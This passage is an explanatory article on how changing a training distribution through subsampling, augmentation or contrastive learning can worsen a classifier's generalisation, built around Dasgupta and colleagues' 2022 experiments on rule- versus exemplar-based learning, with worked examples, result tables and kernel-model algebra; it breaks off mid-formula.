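# How subsampling, augmentation and contrastive learning can worsen generalisation

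## What it means to change the training distribution

Subsampling, data augmentation and contrastive learning are common machine learning techniques that change which examples a model trains on, or which of them it treats as alike. Developers often use them to stop a model from relying on features irrelevant to the task, but sometimes they have the opposite effect. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) raised this concern in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, after an experiment in which models did worse once their training data covered more combinations of features. They designed their own training sets and did not test the techniques as practitioners apply them, so their experiment does not establish whether the same effect causes the harms that other researchers have found in images, text, sound and the safety training of language models.

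The simplest setting is a classifier, a program that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers start with training data, a collection of inputs with correct labels attached, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match those labels. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could label all of these photographs correctly by using the animal's outline, the colour of the ground, or both. These three classifiers can give different labels to a camel on grass, but no training photograph shows one. As Dasgupta and colleagues point out, finite data never determine what a system should do with unseen cases. The outcome depends on the system's inductive bias, meaning the tendency of a model and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others.

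Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) give a real counterpart to the cow example in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They ran recognition software on photographs of cows in different places. The software found and labelled the cows in Alpine pastures, but its most confident labels for a cow by the sea included water, beach and seashore, and did not include any animal.

### Four cells

The feature that defines the correct label, here the animal, is the core feature. The ground is an irrelevant feature, which may occur together with the label in training but does not define it. Some papers call the two "discriminant" and "distractor". A model that links grass with the label "cow" has learned a spurious association. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which uses the same cow-and-camel example, calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

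Two animals and two kinds of ground give four combinations, or cells. Many papers call them groups. Here is an invented training set of 1,000 images:

| | Grass | Sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Camel | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

These counts give the training distribution, which is how often each kind of example and each combination of features occurs. Because the total is fixed and the two animals are equally common, two percentages fully describe it, the share of cows on grass (90%) and the share of camels on grass (2%). A classifier that used only the ground would label 940 of the 1,000 images correctly.

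In principle, the other 60 images are enough to rule out the ground as the definition of a cow, but researchers disagree about how a learner should use such evidence. *Invariant Risk Minimization* compares several collections of images, called environments. If grass appears with 80% of the cows in one environment and 90% in another, the link varies, and a learner should drop it. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues that the 80% collection is enough by itself if each image is treated as its own environment. A fifth of the cows have no grass, so grass cannot be what makes a cow. The paper acknowledges that this test is much stricter, and that it may also reject the features of real cows if some images labelled "cow" contain no cow. Comparison across collections is still in use. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) deliberately builds text-classification training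 sets in which the strength of the spurious correlation differs, because the comparison method depends on that variation.

Nothing in an ordinary classifier's training stops it from using "grass means cow" for most of the images and fitting the 60 exceptions one by one. The background may also be easier to learn than the animal. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) imitates this with a synthetic cow-and-camel task that multiplies the animal's part of the signal by 0.01 and the background's part by 1, so that a classifier needs large weights to rely on the animal alone. A learner's tendency to rely on one feature when two predict the label equally well is called its feature-level bias.

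### What each technique does to the table

Subsampling means removing training examples to change the distribution. A developer could cut every cell down to the size of the smallest, which leaves 10 images in each and discards 960 of the 1,000. In the remaining 40 images, the ground carries no information about the animal. Equalising only the number of cows and camels would change nothing, since there are already 500 of each. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in their survey of the field, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that when some cells are over-represented, a model comes to rely on correlations that fail for the rare ones. The hope is that removing the surplus images will remove the advantage of relying on the ground.

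Augmentation adds altered or generated examples. It can fill cells in the table. If the developer pastes copies of 480 sand camels onto grass and 400 grass cows onto sand, the dataset has 900 cows and 980 camels, each split evenly between the two kinds of ground. Augmentation can also make a feature less informative without changing the balance. If the developer randomly shifts the hues of every picture, camels on grass remain as rare as before, but green no longer identifies grass. Ye and colleagues describe the aim as diversifying the data without collecting more, and reducing the influence of spurious correlations. Users often describe it more loosely, and Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, criticise vague talk of expanding datasets and reducing overfitting, which is the fitting of quirks that will not recur in new data.

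According to Ilse and colleagues, to be certain of breaking the link between animal and landscape, one would have to intervene in the world, for example by moving a cow into a desert. Altering the photographs can simulate that intervention if it changes only features that come from the landscape. They acknowledge that developers usually cannot check this condition. The hue shift might leave the texture of grass intact, so that the model can still use it, or it might scramble the animal's coat colour, which is useful evidence. They argue that augmentation can still help if it weakens the misleading signal more than it damages the useful one.

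Contrastive learning trains a model to represent some pairs of inputs as alike and others as different, without changing the cell counts. A representation is the list of numbers that the model computes from an input. By choosing the pairs, the developer specifies which differences the model should ignore. If a cow on grass and a cow on sand count as alike, and a cow and a camel on the same ground count as different, then the representation should depend on the animal and not on the ground. The invented table gives 22,500 pairs of cows on different ground (450 times 50) and 4,900 such pairs of camels. Every camel pair includes one of the same ten photographs of camels on grass, so pairing adds comparisons but no new examples of that combination.

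People use contrastive learning in the hope of getting a representation that carries over to new data. Ye and colleagues give the example of Correct-n-Contrast, which first trains an ordinary classifier and uses it to find pairs of examples from the same class with dissimilar spurious features. It then trains a second model to represent the examples in each pair similarly. The quality of the pairs therefore depends on how accurately the method guesses which features are spurious.

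### Rules and exemplars

How much a change to the table matters depends on how the learner uses features. Psychologists were arguing about how people use them long before machine-learning researchers took up the question. The idea that people sort objects by simple logical rules goes back to the beginnings of research on concepts in the 1950s and 1960s (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1998, *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*). It is attractive because one short rule replaces a whole class of remembered objects. Early experiments in this tradition inspired the first algorithms for learning decision trees, according to *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024). In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others argued that most natural categories have no such rule, and that some members are better examples than others.

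Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people might do without the rule altogether. In their theory a new item calls up stored examples that resemble it, and the judgement comes from those. The probability of answering "camel" is the item's summed similarity to the stored camels, divided by its summed similarity to everything stored. Similarities multiply across features. Let *a* be the factor (between 0 and 1) for a mismatch in the animal, and *b* the factor for a mismatch in the ground. For a new camel on grass, the table above gives

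P(camel) = (10 + 490*b*) / (10 + 490*b* + 450*a* + 50*ab*).

If both mismatches count equally, with *a* and *b* at 0.2, the new camel on grass gets the right label with probability 0.54, barely better than chance. The same calculation gives 0.96 for a new cow on grass. If *b* is 1 instead, a difference in the ground no longer lowers similarity, and the new camel's probability rises to 0.83 on both grass and sand.

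That last step turns the exemplar model into something close to a rule. In *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, Brumby and Hahn (2017) note that the rule-following part of the model they studied is equivalent to an exemplar model that attends only to the relevant features. Rule-based and exemplar-based generalisation therefore differ by degree, and a learner can fall anywhere between them. Rule-based generalisation classifies a new case by the fewest features that explain the training labels, while exemplar-based generalisation classifies it by its similarity to the training examples over all features.

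People appear to use both rules and similarity to remembered examples. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants learned to predict one number from another. The true relation was V-shaped, and all the training values lay near the point of the V. Everyone coped with new values inside that range. Outside it, some participants continued the arms of the V upwards, while others gave answers no higher than those they had seen in training. Similarity also affects people who know the rule. In experiments that Brumby and Hahn set out to model, participants received a perfectly reliable rule and made errors on only 5 to 9% of the test items, yet they were quicker to accept an item that also resembled the training examples in features that were not part of the rule. Nosofsky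 and Palmeri favour a mixed account, in which people form simple rules and memorise occasional exceptions.

Either tendency can help or hurt, depending on the data. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that a learner which depends on every feature will struggle with new combinations, such as the camel in the meadow. Rules work better in that case, but a learner that applies one rule everywhere will over-generalise when the data contain many rare and irregular cases. If it identifies birds by whether they fly, it will recognise robins but miss penguins, an error it could easily fix by memorising penguins as an exception. A developer who wants fewer spurious associations is asking for more rule-like behaviour on the irrelevant feature, which may make the model less accurate on such exceptions.

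### Three senses of worse generalisation

"Worse" can mean lower average accuracy, which is the share of correct answers over a whole test set. Most people quote this figure, and it depends mostly on the common cells. When the test images have the same proportions as the invented table, the classifier that looks only at the ground scores 94% even though it gets every camel on grass wrong.

Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the cell where the model does worst, shows this problem, and for that classifier it is zero. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Standard training reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the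 worst cell. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the task was to tell blond from dark hair, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst cell, so they had fit the rare images, but what they learned from them did not carry over to new ones.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on CelebA early and switched to a procedure that minimises the loss in the worst cell, average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.8% and worst-group accuracy rose from 25.0% to 88.3%. A claim that a technique "hurt generalisation" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether average or worst-group accuracy fell.

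A model can also fail on a combination that never occurred in training. Worst-group accuracy may miss this, because a test set drawn in the same way as the training set has no images in the empty cell, so a developer has to find or make them. Empty cells arise easily. If the invented table is cut to 100 images at random, there is roughly one chance in three that no camel on grass remains. Dasgupta and colleagues measured this kind of failure on a cell they had kept out of training. Much of the work on subsampling and augmentation instead reports average or worst-group accuracy, and a reader can't tell from a fall in either alone how a model would handle a new combination.

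Dasgupta and colleagues conclude by suggesting that their measures could help diagnose models when the goal is to control behaviour on "non-representative factors". They do not define the phrase, but cite a 2019 paper on how developers should document their models. In context, it plausibly refers to features such as demographic group, recording device or setting, which should not decide the label and may be associated with it differently in training and deployment. Hair colour and sex in CelebA are an example, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 faces in the training set are blond men. Ye and colleagues mention networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on metal tokens that appear in chest X-rays and differ between hospitals. Such a token could predict the diagnosis very well in X-rays from the original hospitals but be useless at another.

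## An experiment in which seeing more combinations made models worse

Dasgupta and colleagues took their method from cognitive psychology, where researchers control which examples people see, then ask about a new one to infer how they form categories. In their illustration, green objects have the made-up name "dax" and purple objects "fep", so colour is the core feature. Every object is also either a diamond or a circle, but shape doesn't affect the name, so it is the irrelevant feature. The training examples never include a green circle. After training, the learner has to name one, and the correct answer is "dax".

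### Three training sets, one test

In the cue-conflict condition, the learner sees green diamonds called "dax" and purple circles called "fep". Colour and shape predict these names equally well, but they predict different names for a green circle. A learner that goes by colour will say "dax" and one that goes by shape will say "fep", so the answer shows which feature it prefers. Earlier studies found that people tend to name objects by shape, so Dasgupta and colleagues expect most people to say "fep". A learner with no preference would say "fep" half the time. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) uses the same design to test systems that accept both pictures and text, giving them two named objects and asking for the name of a third.

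In the zero-shot condition, the learner sees green diamonds and purple diamonds but no circles, so only colour separates daxes from feps. A learner that has worked out the colour rule will call the green circle a dax. So will a learner that compares it with remembered examples, because the circle has the same colour as the daxes and nothing in common with the feps. The condition therefore doesn't distinguish the two kinds of learner, but it is a useful baseline because it tests whether a model has learned the core feature and can apply it to an unfamiliar shape.

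Partial exposure adds purple circles to the zero-shot examples, so the learner has now seen circles, but only as feps. A rule-based learner has seen feps of both shapes, so it concludes that shape does not decide the name and still calls the green circle a dax. An exemplar-based learner has equal support for both names, as under cue conflict, because the green circle resembles the green diamonds in colour and the purple circles in shape.

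The purple circles fit the colour rule, so a model that had learned this rule from diamonds alone would already name them all correctly, and training on them would not require it to change. If a model does worse on green circles after partial exposure than after zero-shot training, it must have started to use shape even though colour was enough.

In slides for their conference talk, Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the same worry with a driving system that should treat a truck in front of a bright sky as an obstacle. If the system's training data included trucks only under dull skies, but clear roads under both dull and bright skies, a rule-based system would still brake for the truck, while an exemplar-based one might not, because every bright sky in its training data came with a clear road.

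### Measuring the two biases

To run the test on real data, Dasgupta and colleagues describe each training set with two numbers, π₀ and π₁. The core feature and the irrelevant feature each take the value 0 or 1. π₀ is the share of examples with core value 0 whose irrelevant feature is 1, and π₁ is the same share among examples with core value 1. If purple and diamond count as 0 and green and circle count as 1, π₀ is the share of purple objects that are circles and π₁ is the share of green objects that are circles. The percentages of cows and camels on grass in the previous section's invented table were numbers of this kind.

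All the main conditions have the same total number of examples, split equally between the two labels. Partial exposure replaces half of the purple diamonds used in zero-shot training with purple circles, so any difference in the results comes from which combinations the model saw, not from how many examples it had.

The two scores are simple differences in accuracy on the held-out cell, averaged over repeated training runs:

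Feature-level bias = accuracy after cue-conflict training − 0.5

EvR = accuracy after zero-shot training − accuracy after partial exposure

Feature-level bias ranges from −0.5, for a model that always follows the irrelevant feature, to 0.5, for one that always follows the core feature. Dasgupta and colleagues give EvR a range from 0 to 1, where 0 indicates a rule-based learner and higher values indicate a more exemplar-based one. After partial exposure, the accuracy of an exemplar-based learner with no preference between the features should fall to about 50%, so its EvR should be at most 0.5. EvR can exceed 0.5 only if accuracy drops below chance, which suggests that the model also prefers the irrelevant feature. It is therefore risky to interpret EvR without also checking feature-level bias.

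Much earlier work summarised a training set with a single number, the correlation between the core feature and the irrelevant one. In terms of the two shares it is

ρ = ((π₀ − π₁)/2) / √(b(1 − b)), where b = (π₀ + π₁)/2.

Here b is the share of all examples in which the irrelevant feature has the value 1, and ρ is positive when that value goes mostly with core value 0. For partial exposure, π₀ is 0.5 and π₁ is 0. The top of the fraction is 0.25, b is 0.25, and the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 is 0.433, so ρ is 0.58. Now take π₀ = 0.825 and π₁ = 0.25. The top is 0.2875, b is 0.5375, and the square root of 0.5375 × 0.4625 is 0.499. The result is again 0.58, although the two training sets look quite different. With 800 invented examples, the conditions would divide as follows:

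| Training condition | π₀ | π₁ | Purple diamonds | Purple circles | Green diamonds | Green circles (the test cell) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero-shot | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 | undefined |
| Partial exposure | 0.5 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Matched correlation | 0.825 | 0.25 | 70 | 330 | 300 | 100 | 0.58 |

The zero-shot set has no correlation because shape never varies in it, and the formula divides zero by zero.

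### Points on a plane

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the scores on data simple enough that they knew in advance how some of the models should behave. Each example was a point on a plane, and only its horizontal position determined the label. The points formed clusters around the four corners of a square, with centres three units from each axis and random scatter of about one unit. The top right corner was the test cell.

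The two features are interchangeable in this set-up apart from their roles, so nothing biases a model towards either, and accuracy after cue-conflict training was exactly at chance. For a model that can only draw a straight line between the classes, this follows from where the clusters sit. Under cue conflict, the training clusters are at the top left and bottom right, and the line that best separates them runs diagonally through the middle of the test cluster. Under both zero-shot training and partial exposure, the best line is vertical and puts the test cluster on the correct side. A linear model should therefore have an EvR of zero, and it did.

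A Gaussian process, which predicts the label of a new point from the labels of training points near it, was at the other extreme, with a high EvR. A neural network with one hidden layer of two units fell between these extremes.

They then changed the models in ways that should affect the score. A Gaussian process has a length-scale, which sets how far the influence of each training point reaches. Shortening it made the model rely on closer neighbours, and EvR rose. They also gave the linear model an extra input, the product of the two coordinates, which let it draw curved boundaries that depend on both features, and its EvR became clearly positive. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, lowered the score, and L1 regularisation, which tends to set weights to exactly zero, brought it back to zero. These checks are the best evidence that EvR measures what it is meant to measure, because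 in each case the experimenters knew how the model used its features.

The paper's main text and appendix give conflicting results for neural networks. According to the main text, wider networks had a higher EvR. The score jumped when the number of hidden units rose from two to 16, but did not change further when 16 units were arranged in four layers. According to the appendix, however, the network with 16 units in one layer had the lowest EvR of all the networks. The experiment therefore gives little basis for predicting EvR from a network's size.

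### Film reviews and the word "film"

For a test on text, Dasgupta and colleagues used IMDb film reviews labelled as positive or negative, with sentiment as the core feature. For the irrelevant feature, they wanted a word that appeared in about half of the reviews and no more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, and they chose "film". A review from their slides, "What a script, what a story, what a mess!", is negative and lacks the word, while "This is hands down the worst film I've ever seen" is negative and contains it.

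The models were LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a text one word at a time, with a single layer of 20 hidden units. Dasgupta and colleagues trained them from 20 random starting points and excluded any that failed to reach 80% on validation data, which are examples set aside to check a model during development. The training set had about 21,000 reviews. On the held-out cell, the accuracies were:

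| Training condition | Accuracy on the held-out cell |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 84% |
| Partial exposure | 30.1% |
| Cue conflict | 19.7% |

The word "film" never appeared in the zero-shot training data, yet models trained on that data classified reviews containing the word with an accuracy of 0.84. Models trained with partial exposure had an accuracy of 0.301, much worse than chance. EvR is the difference between the two accuracies, 0.54.

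Suppose the held-out cell contains the favourable reviews with the word "film". Under partial exposure, half of the hostile reviews contain "film" and none of the favourable ones do. The word is therefore a perfect sign of a hostile review, although its absence is much weaker evidence of a favourable one. A classifier that used only the word would get 75% of the training reviews right. If the validation reviews had the same mix, that is below the 80% cut-off, so the models must have learned something about sentiment as well. But when a favourable review contained "film", they usually relied on the word and classified the review as hostile.

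The cue-conflict result helps explain why the fall was so large. It corresponds to a feature-level bias of −0.3, meaning that one common word was much easier for the models to learn than the sentiment of a whole review. An exemplar-based model with no such preference would have fallen only to about 50%. The further drop to 30.1% probably comes from the preference for the easier feature. The models still scored about ten points higher after partial exposure than under cue conflict, which Dasgupta and colleagues take as a sign that they also made some use of sentiment.

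The word "film" is also a deliberately artificial choice. In the full collection it carries no information about sentiment, and a model trained on all of the reviews would gain little from using it. The researchers created the association by removing a cell. The test shows that a gap in the data can make a harmless feature harmful, even when the core feature still predicts the label perfectly.

### Faces

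CelebA, the celebrity face dataset described in the previous section, labels each photograph with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Any attribute can serve as the core feature and any other as the irrelevant one. Dasgupta and colleagues looked for pairs of attributes that split the dataset fairly evenly, so that every cell had enough photographs. In one pair, the core feature was whether the person wore lipstick, and the irrelevant feature was whether their mouth was open. The researchers trained ResNets, a standard family of image-recognition networks, with 10, 18 or 34 layers and six different widths, on between 4,000 and 40,000 photographs. They ran each configuration 30 times and discarded runs that scored below 75% on validation images from the cells present in training.

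The networks generally performed well after zero-shot training. Partial exposure did not give significantly better results than zero-shot training for any of the six feature pairs, and for some it gave much worse ones. How much worse depended partly on which feature was easier to learn. For instance, the networks learned "male" more easily than "high cheekbones", but an open mouth and lipstick were about equally hard to learn.

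To separate this preference from the exemplar effect, Dasgupta and colleagues converted the accuracies to log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line relating EvR to feature-level bias across the pairs. Where feature-level bias was zero, the line still gave a positive EvR, so partial exposure seems to hurt even when the network has no preference between the two features. However, the line was fitted to only six pairs, five of which involve the attribute "male", so this is weak evidence about images in general.

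Their most practical result concerns blond men, who are rare in CelebA. Partial exposure is a fair approximation of the natural data in this case, since blond women, women with other hair colours and men with other hair colours are all common. The researchers kept blond men out of training altogether and compared two tasks, both on a small ResNet with 10 layers:

| Task | Cell that zero-shot training leaves out | Partial exposure | Zero-shot |
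|---|---|---|---|
| Tell men from women | Blond women | 60.22% (± 7.27) | 75.12% (± 3.09) |
| Tell blond from other hair | Men with other hair colours | 49.78% (± 3.76) | 68.16% (± 3.34) |

The figures are accuracies on blond men, with 95% confidence intervals, and the intervals within each task do not overlap. In the hair-colour task, networks trained only on photographs of women were about 18 percentage points more accurate on blond men than networks also trained on photographs of men with other hair colours. This is probably because all the men in training were labelled "not blond", so the networks learned to treat being male as evidence against blond hair.

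Dasgupta and colleagues describe the change as discarding a neighbouring cell, but their protocol keeps the total number of examples the same. In the hair-colour task, more women with other hair colours would have replaced the missing men. A developer who only deleted photographs would have a smaller training set. The experiment did not measure the effect of that, so it is too early to treat the result as advice to delete data.

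The text also does not give the accuracy on the discarded cell, men with brown hair. A network trained without these men may do worse on them than one trained with them, and in CelebA they far outnumber blond men. The gain of 18 points for blond men might therefore come with a loss for a much larger group. A developer would need both figures to decide whether the change was worthwhile.

A real CelebA classifier would also have a few blond men to learn from, whereas the training data in this experiment had none. The matched-correlation control suggests that including even a modest number of them can make a large difference.

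### Equal correlation, different results

One objection to the idea that EvR measures a separate bias is that models may simply do worse when the training data contain a spurious correlation. Partial exposure introduces a correlation of 0.58 between the core feature and the irrelevant one, while zero-shot training introduces none. If this correlation explains the worse performance, the distinction between rules and exemplars adds nothing to the explanation.

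Dasgupta and colleagues tested this by training on other datasets with the same correlation. In the points-on-a-plane task, they used (π₀, π₁) values of (0.519, 0.01) and (0.661, 0.1), which both give ρ = 0.58. Accuracy on the test cell was much higher than after partial exposure and closer to the zero-shot level. For the faces, they reported results for a dataset with shares of 0.825 and 0.25. The gap to zero-shot accuracy almost disappeared, and so did the positive EvR that had remained at zero feature-level bias in the earlier analysis.

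These datasets had the same correlation as partial exposure but didn't all produce the same accuracy, so the correlation alone doesn't determine how a model generalises. A developer who knows only that the correlation is 0.58 can't tell whether a model will handle the rare combination, because that combination could be missing from the dataset or make up an eighth of the examples.

That difference also limits what the control can establish. In each matched dataset π₁ is above zero, so the model has seen examples from the test cell. This was unavoidable, because when π₁ is zero, ρ reduces to √(π₀/(2 − π₀)), which rises steadily with π₀, so partial exposure is the only dataset with an empty test cell and a correlation of 0.58. The control therefore compares a combination that the model has never seen with one that it has seen, and the model would be expected to do better on the latter. The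 control shows that correlation does not explain everything, but it does not prove that the remaining difference is due to exemplar-based generalisation. The linear models and Gaussian processes provide better evidence for that.

It is hard to tell how few examples made the difference in the simplest task. The main text mentions 300 points in each class, so a π₁ of 0.01 would mean three points in the test cell. But the appendix gives the whole training set as 75 points, so 1% of one class would be less than one point.

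The paper also compares two ways of lowering the correlation from its value under partial exposure. One is to reduce π₀, which removes purple circles and moves the data towards the zero-shot condition. The other is to raise π₁, which adds green circles and moves the data towards an equal mix of all four combinations. For example, setting (π₀, π₁) to either (0.32, 0) or (0.5, 0.1) gives a correlation of 0.436. Developers often face a similar choice between removing examples of a common combination and finding more of a rare one.

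Dasgupta and colleagues do not make clear which of the two ways of lowering the correlation is better. In the main text, they say that the two lead to different behaviour. In the appendix, they say that adding the missing combination increases EvR more than moving towards zero-shot does, which taken literally means that it widens the gap. But they report in the main text that accuracy rose towards the zero-shot level in the matched-correlation datasets, which also add the missing combination, so "increases" may be a slip for "decreases". For the faces, they found no clear difference between the two ways.

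### How far the result reaches

The models were small even by the standards of 2022. The text experiment used one kind of LSTM, and the plane experiment used networks with at most 16 hidden units. The ResNets covered a wider range, but neither their depth nor their width affected EvR. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that all of the ResNets may already have been able to learn complicated boundaries, so that extra parameters changed nothing. They acknowledge that they can't say which properties of a model determine its EvR. Their results may not hold for every network, since Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, found rule-based behaviour in some settings and exemplar-based behaviour in others.

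In other experiments, training on more combinations has helped. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise both an object and its viewing angle. One of their datasets had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six angles, a grid of 36 combinations. They held out one cell in each row and column, and trained on a growing number of the others while keeping the total number of images fixed. As training covered more of the grid, accuracy improved substantially on the held-out combinations but fell somewhat on familiar ones.

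These findings can be reconciled by looking at which combinations each experiment added. Madan and colleagues kept every object and every angle in the same number of training cells, so no angle became a special sign of one object as the number of cells grew. Partial exposure introduces a new value of the irrelevant feature and pairs it with only one label, so that value does predict the label. The tasks also differ, because the networks Madan and colleagues trained had to report the angle as well. The angle was therefore relevant, and it was useful for the networks to represent it separately from the object.

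The experiment with faces fits this explanation. The networks did well when trained on two of the four combinations, worse with three, and about as well with all four as with two, even when the four appeared in unequal numbers. Dasgupta and colleagues write that greater feature coverage "worsens systematic generalization", but the evidence, including their own results, supports only the narrower claim that coverage can hurt when it is lopsided.

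More data of the same kind would probably not have removed the problem. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes a 50-layer ResNet trained on a small set of combinations. The researchers increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images on two datasets, and up to 120,000 on two others, but this brought only limited improvement on unseen combinations. Across the paper's datasets, networks were perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy fell by 60 to 80% on unseen ones. Increasing the variety of combinations helped more, which is consistent with the results of Madan and colleagues.

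Dasgupta and colleagues name subsampling, augmentation and contrastive learning in their conclusion, but none of their conditions matches these techniques as developers normally use them. They built the conditions by selecting photographs from CelebA, but the usual form of subsampling, which cuts every cell to the size of the smallest, would have left no data because one cell was empty. Zero-shot training instead empties a second cell. Augmentation alters or generates examples, but they did neither, and the examples that hurt their models were genuine and correctly labelled. Contrastive learning is even further from the experiment, since no condition changed which pairs of inputs a model learned to treat as alike.

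## Why learners that compare examples pick up irrelevant features

After partial exposure, the models of Dasgupta and colleagues began to use an unnecessary feature. We can trace how this happens in kernel models, because they explicitly compare new inputs with training examples, and a few lines of algebra give their outputs on small problems.

A kernel model computes the similarity between a new input and every training example, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results:

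output(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, a₁ to aₙ are the weights, and K is the kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs. If the labels are +1 and −1, the sign of the output gives the predicted label, and a small disturbance could change that label when the output is near zero. Training chooses weights that make the outputs for the training examples match their labels. The Gaussian processes of the previous section work this way. Medin and Schaffer's exemplar theory is similar, but in the simple form given earlier it counts every stored example equally, whereas a kernel model's weight for one example depends on the rest of the training set.

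### A worked example with three objects

Suppose a kernel model has to learn to distinguish the daxes (green, +1) from the feps (purple, −1) in the previous section. Let the similarity of two objects be 1 if they are identical, *d* if they share only the colour, *t* if they share only the shape, and 0 if they share neither. These values are invented for illustration.

Zero-shot training uses one purple diamond and one green diamond. Their similarity is *t*, and the weights that fit both labels exactly are −1/(1 − *t*) and +1/(1 − *t*). The green circle has similarity *d* to the green diamond and 0 to the purple one, so the output for it is

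*d*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive whenever *d* is, and the model correctly answers "dax".

Partial exposure adds a purple circle with the label −1. If *p*, *g* and *c* are the weights of the purple diamond, the green diamond and the purple circle, an exact fit requires

*p* + *tg* + *dc* = −1
*tp* + *g* = 1
*dp* + *c* = −1

The output for the green circle is *dg* + *tc*, because it shares its colour with the green diamond and its shape with the purple circle. Solving the equations gives

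(*d* − *t*) + 2*dt*(1 + *t* − *d*)/(1 − *d*² − *t*²).

After cue-conflict training, which uses only the green diamond and the purple circle, the model would also output the term *d* − *t*. The rest comes from the purple diamond, the only object showing that diamonds can be feps too.

| | *d* = 0.2, *t* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.1, *t* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the green circle, zero-shot | 0.25 | 0.25 |
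| Weight of the purple diamond, partial exposure | −1.09 | −2.38 |
| Weight of the green diamond, partial exposure | 1.22 | 2.43 |
| Weight of the purple circle, partial exposure | −0.78 | −0.76 |
| Output for the green circle, partial exposure | 0.087 | −0.21 |

The extra example cuts the output to about a third when colour and shape count equally towards similarity, but the answer is still right. If shape counts more, the same example changes the answer to "fep".

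After zero-shot training, the model would already output −0.25, which has the right sign, for the purple circle in both columns. But the label is −1, so an exact fit has to lower the output by another 0.75. It does this by putting a negative weight on the purple circle, and that weight also lowers the output for every other circle. Ordinary training of a neural classifier creates a similar pressure, because the loss keeps falling as the outputs for correctly classified examples move further from zero.

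With *d* at 0.1, the model gets the green circle wrong only when *t* is between about 0.13 and 0.78. A higher *t* makes it right again, because *d* and *t* together account for most of the similarity between identical objects, leaving little that belongs only to an exact combination such as "purple circle". When *d* + *t* = 1, the model is equivalent to adding one number for the colour and one for the shape, and the only such sum that fits all three examples ignores the shape.

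The purple circle still lowers the output for the green circle when objects with nothing in common have a similarity above zero. If similarities multiply across features, as in Medin and Schaffer's theory and in the most common kernel for Gaussian processes, two objects that differ in both features have similarity *dt*. The output for the green circle is then *d* after zero-shot training and *d* − *t* + *dt* after partial exposure, which is lower by *t*(1 − *d*). If *d* and *t* are both 0.2, the outputs are 0.2 and 0.04. Shortening a Gaussian process's length-scale reduces both similarities. When they are equal, the output after partial exposure is the square of the zero-shot output, so it shrinks faster. This would explain why EvR rose when Dasgupta and colleagues shortened the length-scale.

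### Adding up features and combinations

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, give a general theory of how kernel models handle new combinations. The theory is also relevant to neural networks, because very wide networks, or networks that start with large weights, behave approximately like kernel models. Its main version assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many features they share. Lippl and Stachenfeld treat zero-shot training and partial exposure as test cases, and their formulas match those above when *d* and *t* are equal.

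The central result is that these models are "conjunction-wise additive". For an object from the training set, the output is the sum of a value for its colour, a value for its shape and a value for that exact pair. For an unseen pair, the model has no value for the pair, so it can only add the values for the colour and the shape. With more than two features, it also adds values for any smaller combinations that occurred in training.

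The model therefore cannot learn some tasks, however much it trains. One is judging whether two items belong to the same hidden class, such as inferring that A matches C given that A matches B and B matches C. A kernel model can learn every training pair and still fail to make this inference, because no sum of one value for the first item and one for the second can express "same class".

A model can name a green circle by its colour, because the right answer needs only a value for the colour. Whether it learns to do so depends on what Lippl and Stachenfeld call salience, the share of similarity that each feature or combination of features contributes. In the worked example with *d* and *t* at 0.2, colour and shape each contribute 20%, and the exact pair of colour and shape contributes 60%. Among the solutions that fit the data, training favours the one with the smallest weights, which usually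 spreads weight across all the available features and combinations, including the exact pair.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call the resulting loss a memorisation leak. It is already present after zero-shot training, when the green circle gets 0.25 instead of 1. To measure it, they use an addition task in which each of two items stands for a hidden number and the model has to output the sum. Training covers every pair in which at least one item comes from a set of *p* anchor numbers. If the anchors average zero, as do all the numbers together, the model's answer to a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

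*m* = *pS*/(1 + (*p* − 2)*S*),

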